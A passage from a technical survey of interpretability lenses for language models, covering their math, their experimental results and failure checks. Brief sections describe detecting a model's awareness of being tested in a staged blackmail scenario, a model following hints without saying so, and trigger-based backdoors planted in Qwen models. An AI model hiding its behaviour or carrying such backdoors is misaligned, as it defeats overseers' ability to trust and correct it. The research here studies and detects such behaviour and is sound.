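| Attention | Gradients pass through the attention weights | Hold the attention pattern fixed | Removing a lens vector can then have a larger effect on the output |
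| Later positions | All t′ ≥ t | Only t′ = t, or only t′ > t | Broadly similar results |
| Combining prompts | Mean | Median | The mean, with the default target, is slightly better at recovering intermediates |
| Text | Similar to pretraining data | Leave out the first tokens, or positions before punctuation | No meaningful improvement |

A larger change, averaging over only some of the positions, may help more. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. When they averaged only the top 10% to 20% of positions by this measure, the lens recovered correct intermediate concepts significantly more often.

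Choosing the target layer takes more care in unusual architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the standard 1,000 prompts on models that apply the same layers repeatedly. A lens that targeted the last repetition gave poor readings, and changing only the target fixed this.

Errors in the code can be hard to notice. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describe four wrong attempts that all returned plausible numbers and were caught only by comparison with a published lens. It is therefore worth fitting a lens first on a model that already has a published one. One convention to check is that "layer ℓ" means the residual stream leaving block ℓ, not entering it.

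### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity, so it needs no fitting. It works well in late layers, where little computation remains, but degrades in earlier ones, where the model represents the same concepts in different coordinates. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

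The *tuned lens* fits a linear map and a constant vector for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early, in place of the intermediate steps. On one multi-step question, the Jacobian lens's top reading changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers progressed. The tuned lens's top reading was "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" appearing in some layers at lower ranks. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards using any early clue to the output, so the map learns to predict the answer instead of showing the current step.

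A simplified example shows how a derivative can miss a relationship that a fitted line captures. Let h be 1 if the model has inferred "spider" and 0 if it has not, and suppose later layers switch on "eight" through a sharp threshold at h = ½. In the data, "eight" is on exactly when h is 1, so a fitted line has slope 1 and maps "spider" to "eight". But the threshold function is flat at 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero on every input. The averaged Jacobian therefore contains only the "spider" signal that the residual stream carries forward.

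This difference depends on h taking two well-separated values. Yan and colleagues use Stein's identity to show that if activations are normally distributed, the averaged Jacobian exactly equals the slope of a least-squares fit. If h were normally distributed in the example, some of its values would fall on the steep part of the threshold, and the average derivative would then include "eight" too. Derivatives therefore have an advantage over regression only when activations are not normally distributed.

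Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The sets included two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. They measured how often the intermediate concept appeared among each lens's top k tokens at any layer, over a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step questions and word associations and a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors.

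The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor check on a newly fitted lens, and a few dozen questions with known intermediate steps are a better one. The logit lens is still worth trying first because it needs no fitting and finds much of the same content in later layers.

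### Ranking, decomposing and swapping

The simplest way to use the lens is to list the top tokens at a chosen layer and position. Another is to follow a single word by computing v_w·h at every layer and position. A third is to count how many of the top tokens are on a word list. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts how many of the top ten tokens express falsity. Its list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words because the readings for Qwen mix the two languages.

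A ranking can be repetitive, since words with similar meanings often have similar vectors. *Sparse non-negative decomposition* gives a shorter list by approximating h as a sum of at most k lens vectors with positive weights. A greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit adds vectors one at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remainder (h minus the current sum), and readjusts the weights. Take vectors (1, 0) for "big", (0.96, 0.28) for "large" and (0, 1) for "red", and let h = (2, 1). The dot products are 2, 2.2 and 1, so the ranking is "large", "big", "red". The decomposition also picks "large" first. The remainder is then (−0.11, 0.38), which "red" matches best, so the final result is 2.08 × "large" + 0.42 × "red", without "big". However, 2 × "big" + 1 × "red" fits h equally well. Such decompositions are not unique because there are more lens vectors than dimensions.

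The *J-space* is the set of all activations that such sums can produce exactly, usually with k no greater than 25. It is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can require more than k vectors. Gurnee and colleagues chose 25 because, in the middle layers, lens vectors beyond that number typically improve the approximation less than random directions do. A sum of 25 lens vectors explains at most 10% more of the variance than 25 random directions do. Most of the variance in the residual stream therefore lies outside the J-space.

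The lens works on any direction in the residual stream, not only on activations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) decomposes such directions and lists their highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. This can help label features found by other methods. Gurnee and colleagues describe an SAE feature that responded most to scientific prose, which would suggest a label like "technical writing", but the lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the feature was suppressed, Claude remarked that a staged blackmail scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28, which supports the lens's label.

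To test whether the model uses a concept, one can exchange it for another. The *coordinate swap* works as follows:

1. Put the lens vectors of the two concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse. These are the weights with which the two vectors best reproduce h.
3. Exchange the two entries of c to get c′, and replace h with h + V(c′ − c).

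For example, let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and let h = (2.3, 0.4, 4). The dot products are 2.3 and 1.7, so "ant" looks strongly present, largely because the two vectors overlap. The coordinates are 2 and 0.5. Swapping them gives 0.5 and 2, and the activation becomes (1.7, 1.6, 4). The third component stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

In the experiments, researchers usually apply the swap at every position across a band of layers. Neuronpedia warns that this can easily have too strong an effect on smaller models, so swaps on them should cover fewer layers.

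### Which layers to read

In Sonnet 4.5, readings are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones become predictions of the next token. Two statistics help locate the corresponding band in another model. The excess kurtosis of the token scores, which measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest, is close to zero in the early layers and rises where readings become meaningful. Next-token accuracy jumps at the upper end of the band. The Qwen3-8B lens fitted on 24 texts covers layers 8 to 32 of 36, and its main measurement uses layers 16 to 28.

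The early noise could mean that the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words, or that the lens fails to read them. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the errors of the linear approximation in Qwen3-8B grow with distance from the output. But Gurnee and colleagues found a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. Something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain readable concepts.

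### Evidence that the model uses what the lens reads

The central experiments use questions with an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step questions, drawing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

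Such a swap could work merely because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6". If so, swapping the answers directly should work at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The researchers also checked the order of steps on an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then changed each value using differences between average activations, which don't depend on the lens. Changing 21 redirected the answer only at around layer 71, changing 42 only at around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The two methods agree closely on when each step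 happens, though this is only one prompt.

Another experiment measured how much of a concept's representation the lens captures. To get a concept vector without the lens, the researchers recorded the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a sum of 16 lens vectors, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it, while they swapped in a different item. They also split probes for the unstated step in 90 two-step questions in the same way, using 25 lens vectors, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance.

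| What they swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept vector or probe | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers test whether the remainder has its effect by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. Most of the effect disappears when they prevent this.

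The two-step results are stronger evidence than the naming results, because the swapped concept is not the word the model outputs. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so its component should be good at changing which word the model says in the naming experiment. The researchers also rescaled all the changes in the naming experiment to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times relative to the remainder. The comparison of 59% with 5% therefore measures effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes in normal operation.

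Success also varies by type of concept. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the number swaps did. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so it helps to check that concept's strength before interpreting a failed swap.

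Even a strong reading does not prove that the model is using the concept for its current task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer when they asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. It broke lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length, while no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

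### Concepts longer than one token

The basic lens shows "blackmail" only as "black", because Claude's vocabulary splits the word. How much this matters depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" on lines of verse, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, though this result is preliminary.

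Adding up the vectors of a phrase's tokens is not a solution, since "black hole" and "hole black" would then get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues propose the *template lens*, which builds a vector for each word on a chosen list of about 12,700. Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages, the vector is

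t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. On 126 questions with intermediates of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words and the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with that for "Beethoven" changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead like the tuned lens, and each word takes a few hundred forward passes. It also gives up part of the original advantage, because passages written for a particular word are labelled examples in all but name.

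The *oracle lens* removes the fixed list but requires training two auxiliary models. One learns to turn phrases into template vectors, and the other learns to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. For the blackmail scenario, the lens produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". On Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance in whitened activations.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of that preparation with *Concept Lens*:

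1. Take tokens from the Jacobian lens's ranking as possible first tokens, and have the model complete each one into a concept, given the original prompt.
2. Insert each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Average the activations over that last sentence, after subtracting what is typical at each position.
3. Find a vector at the layer of interest that has nearly the same effect when multiplied by that layer's J_ℓ.
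4. Rank the candidates, together with ordinary tokens, by how well their effects align with the original activation.

They tested step 2 by splitting words that are normally single tokens, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Out of 500 lens vectors, the word's own was the closest to the resulting vector in at least 98% of cases. When they averaged the vectors of the two fragments instead, the figure was at most 66.8%.

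On 2,400 questions with intermediates of several tokens, Concept Lens placed the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five open models, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Replacing the Jacobian lens in Concept Lens with the R-lens, another single-token lens, raised its average to 54.5%. Most failures happened in step 1. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and lens.

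## What the Jacobian lens favours and what it misses

The averaged Jacobian behind the J-lens gives some directions far more weight than others. Ostrow and colleagues show that a direction's weight depends on how large its effects on the final layer are, how steady they are across later tokens, and how similar they are across contexts. A feature that scores low on any of these can be missing from the readings even if the model relies on it.

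### Three factors

Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from an activation in context c (a prompt and a position in it) to the final layer τ tokens later. Write G(c) for the average of K over τ, and J for the average of G over contexts. For a unit direction v, define

- magnitude: a(v) = mean over c and τ of ‖K(c, τ)v‖
- consistency across positions: ρ_τ(v) = (mean over c of ‖G(c)v‖) / a(v)
- consistency across contexts: ρ_c(v) = ‖Jv‖ / (mean over c of ‖G(c)v‖)

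When we multiply the three, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

‖Jv‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v).

Both ratios lie between 0 and 1, because the length of an average vector never exceeds the average length.

Suppose a step along v changes the final layer by (6, 0) at the next token and by (0, 8) at the one after in one context, and by (6, 0) and (0, −8) in a second context. The average length of these four changes is 7. Averaging over tokens within each context gives (3, 4) and (3, −4), both of length 5, and averaging those two vectors gives (3, 0), of length 3. The factors are therefore 7, 5/7 and 3/5, and their product is 3.

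The top right singular vector of J is the direction with the largest product, and each later one has the largest product among directions perpendicular to those before it. This is an identity, so it holds for any network, but it doesn't determine which features have large factors. The sentiment direction in the earlier example, which "not" reverses, has a large magnitude but zero consistency across contexts, so the lens cannot show it.

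The same biases affect token readings, because each token's lens vector is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors of J. Each singular vector's weight is its singular value times the dot product of the matching left singular vector and the token's unembedding row.

None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. A step along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of a step along the second changes sign from token to token and at random between contexts, so J keeps only the first. If the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the direction J keeps has about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises that share to 99% and leaves J unchanged. The theory is therefore compatible with the small share of variance that the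 original experiments found in the J-space, but does not predict it.

### A test with known hidden states

To test the theory on data with known structure, the researchers generated sequences from three hidden states that evolve independently. In most of the experiments, each state is one of eight positions on a ring. At each step, with probability λ, the state moves round the ring by a fixed number of positions (its velocity), sometimes one more or one fewer. Otherwise it jumps to a random position. About one token in five reveals all three positions and the rest are blank, so a good predictor has to carry its beliefs about the positions forward through the blanks.

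The ideal predictor, called a Bayes filter, has an exact formula here. As in modular addition, a cosine and a sine represent each place, and we can combine them into one complex number. At every step the filter multiplies its belief by α = λke^(iθ), where θ is the angle the state turns through and k, about 0.85 in these tasks, accounts for the random extra steps. A revealed place matters only until the next reveal. If ε is the chance of a reveal, the influence shrinks on average by r = (1 − ε)|α| per token. Adding up the influence on all later tokens gives the singular value

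σ = |α| r / |1 − re^(iθ)|.

If the state does not move, θ = 0 and the denominator is 1 − r. If it jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every step, θ = π and the denominator is 1 + r, because successive effects have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The researchers then trained eight two-layer transformers for each task, each with a 128-dimensional residual stream. These predicted the next token about as well as the filter. The researchers changed one factor at a time and compared the order of the lens's singular vectors with the order the theory predicted. For each hidden state, they used regression to find the plane that represents its cosine and sine. They then matched each singular vector to the state whose plane it overlapped most.

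| What they varied between the three states | Values | Factor in the ideal predictor | Order in the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence λ | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude: 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Velocity, in places per step | 0, 2, 4 | Consistency across positions: 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted in every run at the embedding, and in all but one run after the first layer |
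| How often a visible key inverts the revealed state | ½, ⅛, never | Consistency across contexts: 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, but with more noise |

The last task uses rings of two places. A key in the previous token indicates whether the revealed place is the true one or its opposite, so the model must interpret the same token differently in different contexts. Several singular vectors matched other patterns, mainly the key and whether the current token reveals anything. The transformers' consistency across contexts also differed from the filter's. It was well above the predicted zero for the state that the key inverts half the time, and lower than predicted for the other two states.

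The formula also predicts when two states should swap ranks. For example, suppose one state has persistence 0.95 and makes a quarter turn at every step. With the study's other settings, a state that does not turn should outrank it once its own persistence exceeds about 0.65. In the Bayes filter, the swaps happened at the predicted points. In 220 further transformers, the crossing points were off by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers.

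Shai and colleagues had to know the ideal beliefs before they could use regression to find them in a network. The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian pick out the right planes without that knowledge, which the researchers used only to check the result. But this was an easy case, because the network had only a handful of independent features to represent in 128 dimensions and so didn't need superposition. The test also examined singular vectors rather than the word readings people use the lens for.

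### Lenses tuned to fast-changing information

A plain average over later tokens cancels any effect that alternates. If a feature changes the final layer by −1, +1, −1, +1 over the next four tokens, the average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues therefore propose a family of lenses that multiply each term by a rotating factor before averaging:

J^ω = mean over c and τ of e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ).

Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary lens. With ω = π, the factor is −1 at odd τ and +1 at even τ, so each of the four effects becomes +1 and their average is 1. On the task with three velocities, sweeping ω made each hidden state stand out at the frequency of its own rotation, though the published curves come from a single run. The researchers suggest that high frequencies could isolate information that changes word by word, such as syntax, but they have not tried this on a language model.

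### The least-squares account

Yan and colleagues approach the lens from regression. They ask for the matrix W that best predicts the average future final-layer state f(h) from the activation h. The least-squares answer is W = Cov(f, h)Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of h. To connect this to derivatives, let p be the probability density of h. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

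E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) (∇log p(h))ᵀ].

If h is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, then ∇log p(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the right-hand side becomes Cov(f, h)Σ⁻¹, which is Stein's lemma. The J-lens would then forecast what the model will represent at the end, averaged over the coming tokens.

The equality can fail badly for other distributions. For f(h) = h³ and a standard normal h, the average derivative, 3E[h²], and the regression slope, E[h⁴]/E[h²], are both 3. If h is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1.

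Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, since a few coordinates take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a term for this in their error formula, and they found that in Qwen3-8B it shrinks in layers closer to the output. The least-squares account is therefore most plausible in late layers, where the logit lens already works. Another reason to doubt the account is that the tuned lens, which is also a fitted linear map, gives very different readings from the Jacobian lens, although it is trained to match the current output rather than the average future state.

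The same researchers measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, using the squared size of the Jacobian from position t to position t′. Large values fall into two patterns. In the first, t′ is equal or close to t, which corresponds to preparing the next token or two (the "short horizons" of the title). In the second, a few positions affect many later ones or receive effects from many earlier ones, and the researchers associate this pattern with "sparse concepts". They then refitted the lens on selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten tokens.

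| Pairs of positions used | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only (t′ = t) | 17.1 |
| All except the same position | 15.0 |

On questions in other languages, filtering raised the count from 40 to 48 with the largest 20%, but on two-step questions it lowered the count slightly. The count also rises when a lens shows the same concept in more places, so a higher count may not mean that the lens finds concepts in more prompts. Leaving out the same-position terms failed to separate the two patterns because it weakened both next-token prediction and the recovery of concepts.

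### The logit lens wins on GPT-2

In one attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, the simpler logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium one (355 million), with a near tie at the remaining layer. The main measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own next-token prediction, on 60 prompts. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

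A coding error is an unlikely explanation. Setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives agreed with direct perturbations of the network to about one part in a million. Refitting on more text (150 sequences instead of 30) left the results essentially unchanged.

The choice of score explains much of the result. On Claude, too, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token poorly, but it was the best at recovering intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. The replication also measured the probability each lens gave to the actual tokens one to five places ahead, which is closer to the lens's definition. On this score, the Jacobian lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats in the small model, a factor of several thousand in probability. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at one token ahead to 7.3 at five. This result is harder to dismiss, but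 confident errors lower log-probabilities sharply, and nothing in the fitting procedure calibrates the lens's confidence. The score also misses concepts that shape the following text without appearing in it.

Model size alone is probably not the cause. In another replication, which used a prompt that requires going from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, "Paris" was among the lens's top few tokens between layers 7 and 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while the logit lens showed noise until about layer 22. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, runs a fitted lens on the even smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and reports that its output is readable in the middle layers, where the logit lens fails.

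GPT-2 may be unusual. The logit lens works better on it than on many other models, so the Jacobian lens has less to correct. GPT-2 also has a few coordinates with enormous values, and the fit is sensitive to the first tokens of each prompt. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the early-layer ranks from roughly 8,300 to 400, though the logit lens still did better. A fairer test on GPT-2 would use only questions that have a known unstated step and that the model answers correctly.

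### Suggesting explanations and confirming them

An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic to comment on the original work considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer thinks models do keep intermediate results in a shared working memory, but that token directions only approximate it, so the lens should miss some concepts and show others that are not there. In one case there, the lens showed that the model had interpreted a piece of text as a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into its input. The reviewer would not have thought of that explanation without the lens, but could then have tested it in other ways.

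The reviewer expects the errors to matter more in interventions. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept in place, and a stronger intervention to compensate also amplifies the part of the vector unrelated to the concept. In a long answer, suppressing words about being tested also makes the model less likely to write them, and their absence from its text can then change what it does next, whether or not the lens had found an internal belief.

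There is little direct evidence on false positives. In one preregistered test, a user applied a published lens to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes follows hints without saying so, and used the readings to detect when it had. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a baseline that used only the words in the transcript. The difference fell short of the margin set in advance, so the lens showed no clear advantage over reading the text. On control inputs without hints, with labels copied from the hinted versions, it scored 0.591. The interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, so if the score is an AUROC, the lens may have picked up a little structure unrelated to hints, although the tester read the result as chance. The test found no sign that the lens was inventing its readings wholesale.

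### Denoised variants

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* traces much of the early-layer noise to the backward pass, where errors accumulate from layer to layer. The *R-lens* changes three things during differentiation:

1. It treats the scale factor in each normalisation layer as a constant.
2. It treats the nonlinear factor in each activation function as a constant.
3. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, it halves the gradient through each.

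The third rule corrects double counting. For x · x, the derivative times x is 2x², twice the output, so the rule halves it to x². The first two rules also appear in Golden's detached Jacobian, but the R-lens does not modify the attention gradients, and it averages over prompts.

The R-lens recovered intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, where it was no better. Its advantage grew with model size, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it there.

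Readings this early could be just word associations, so the researchers also removed the directions for the intermediate concepts as the models answered 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens directions. The exceptions were two smaller models when the researchers removed directions from only the first half of the layers. At least some of the early noise therefore comes from the J-lens itself rather than from a lack of readable content.

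A less accurate derivative gives more effective directions, perhaps partly because it can better predict the effect of a large change. In the earlier example, x · sigmoid(x) at x = 1, the ordinary derivative is better for a small step. But removing x entirely lowers the output by 0.731, which is what the frozen version predicts, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.928.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add a second correction because some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their *J++ lens* groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster using the R-lens's backward pass, and combines the results with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. A final filter removes spurious tokens. The weights are learned from tasks with known intermediate steps, such as identifying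 the heart when asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The method therefore needs some labelled examples, but not of the concept a user later wants to find. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, and describe the work as preliminary.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), an independent comparison, supports the gain. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. One model, for example, wrote about whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music. They then decoded into words the main directions in which training had changed the weights.

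| Lens | Median rank of a whale word across layers | Rank after combining all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 158 | 62 |
| Jacobian lens | 15.5 | 69 |
| J++ lens | 8.5 | 4 |

The Jacobian lens improved results for the typical layer but not for the list combined across layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the Jacobian lens in 11. It gave mixed results when Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences in activations instead of weights. In one setting, the words it ranked highly for the backdoored model ranked just as highly for a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Treating those words as evidence of a backdoor would therefore have raised a false alarm for the control model, even if they correctly reflected what training had changed.

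*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) suggests starting with a decision table from the research programme MATS to choose among the variants. It also recommends reading the description of WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses of this kind, to understand which tasks a lens should do well on.

### Recognising a noisy reading

Several symptoms are visible in the token lists themselves, and a few cheap checks catch others.

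- Early-layer noise often consists of word fragments and symbols, such as "euw", "zinho", rows of asterisks or half of a Chinese word. If these fill the list, a later layer or an R-lens is worth trying before concluding that the layer holds nothing.
- The same tokens appear for unrelated inputs. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, met this in models that process images, where uninformative tokens buried the name of the object in the picture. They subtract the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. The same subtraction works for text, with ordinary prompts in place of photographs.
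- Commas, spaces and other very common tokens lead the list. In GPT-2, a constant that both lenses add to the token scores has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency, so a lens can rank the right token fairly high without using the activation. When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens suddenly won at 7 of 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens over 60 prompts, all of them filler, and the surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier coordinates.
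- Random directions decode to the same words. J stretches any input most along its leading singular vectors, so tokens aligned with those can rank highly whatever the activation contains. Decoding a few dozen random vectors of typical length gives a list of tokens to distrust at that layer.
- The reading changes when one refits the lens on a different half of the prompts.

A reading can pass all of these checks and still be irrelevant to the question. The most informative test for a suspected concept is to compare the prompt with a matched one that differs only in whether the concept should be present. If the word ranks equally high in both, its rank is not evidence for the concept.

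## Gradients with respect to the parameters

The methods so far mostly differentiate with respect to an input or an activation. Differentiating with respect to the weights instead lets us compare inputs. Two inputs count as similar if the same small change to the weights would affect both outputs.

### A kernel over inputs

The *empirical neural tangent kernel* (eNTK) measures this similarity as a dot product of gradients. For a single output f,

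K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ),

where the sum runs over all parameters. The AGOP also multiplies gradients in pairs, but it sums over inputs and leaves one row per coordinate. The eNTK sums over parameters and leaves one row per input. For N inputs, each eigenvector of K therefore has N entries, one number for each data point.

K also describes how training on one input affects the output on another. A step of gradient descent on x′ changes f(x) by about −η K(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′), where η is the step size and L the loss. If the loss is squared error and the weights move so little that K stays constant, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The network therefore learns the top eigenvectors first and ends up equivalent to a kernel regression with K. The weights of realistic networks move too far for this theory to apply. Lin presents the idea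 that the top eigenvectors are features as a conjecture to be tested by experiment.

The kernel for a single weight matrix has a simple form. Let h be the vector that the matrix multiplies, and g the gradient of f with respect to the result. The gradient for the matrix is ghᵀ, so

K(x, x′) = (h·h′)(g·g′).

Two inputs get a high value if the activations entering the matrix are similar for both and the network's output depends on the matrix's output in a similar way.

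In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane along unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120° to one another. Let f be the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·h) over the three, and suppose that, of six inputs, three contain only the first feature, two only the second and one only the third. Each input switches on a single ReLU, so g·g′ is 1 for inputs with the same feature and 0 otherwise. K therefore has a 3 × 3 block of ones, a 2 × 2 block of ones and a single 1 along its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√3, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, and each picks out one feature. The singular vectors of the Jacobian could not separate all three. The eigenvectors of K are perpendicular in a space with one dimension per input, so the width of the layer doesn't limit them in the same way. If the three features were equally common, however,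 the eigenvalues would tie and the eigenvectors could be any mixture of the features. Features that often occur together would also mix.

One can also use an eigenvector ψ to score an input x outside the dataset by computing Σᵢ ψᵢK(xᵢ, x). This score serves as a detector for the feature, but it does not give a direction in which to change an activation.

### Computing the eigenvectors

A network with C outputs has a C × C block of kernel values for every pair of inputs. For N inputs, we can keep a single output, which leaves an N × N matrix, or combine all the blocks into one NC × NC matrix, K = JJᵀ, where J has one row of parameter gradients per input and output. Summing over only one layer's parameters shows where a feature arises. In a small network, we can build the matrix and use a standard eigenvalue solver. In a large one, even the gradients don't fit in memory. For 1,000 inputs, 100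 million parameters and 100 outputs, they take up 40,000 GB. Lin instead uses *Lanczos iteration*, which is related to the power iteration described earlier but keeps all the vectors it has visited, not just the last one.

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Jᵀv by backpropagation, then multiply the result by J with forward-mode differentiation. This gives Kv without storing J or K, and one can add it up over small batches of inputs.
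3. Subtract from Kv its components along all earlier vectors, and rescale the remainder to length 1. This is the next v.
4. Repeat for 2k steps to approximate the top k eigenvectors. They come from a small matrix that describes how K acts on the vectors collected so far.

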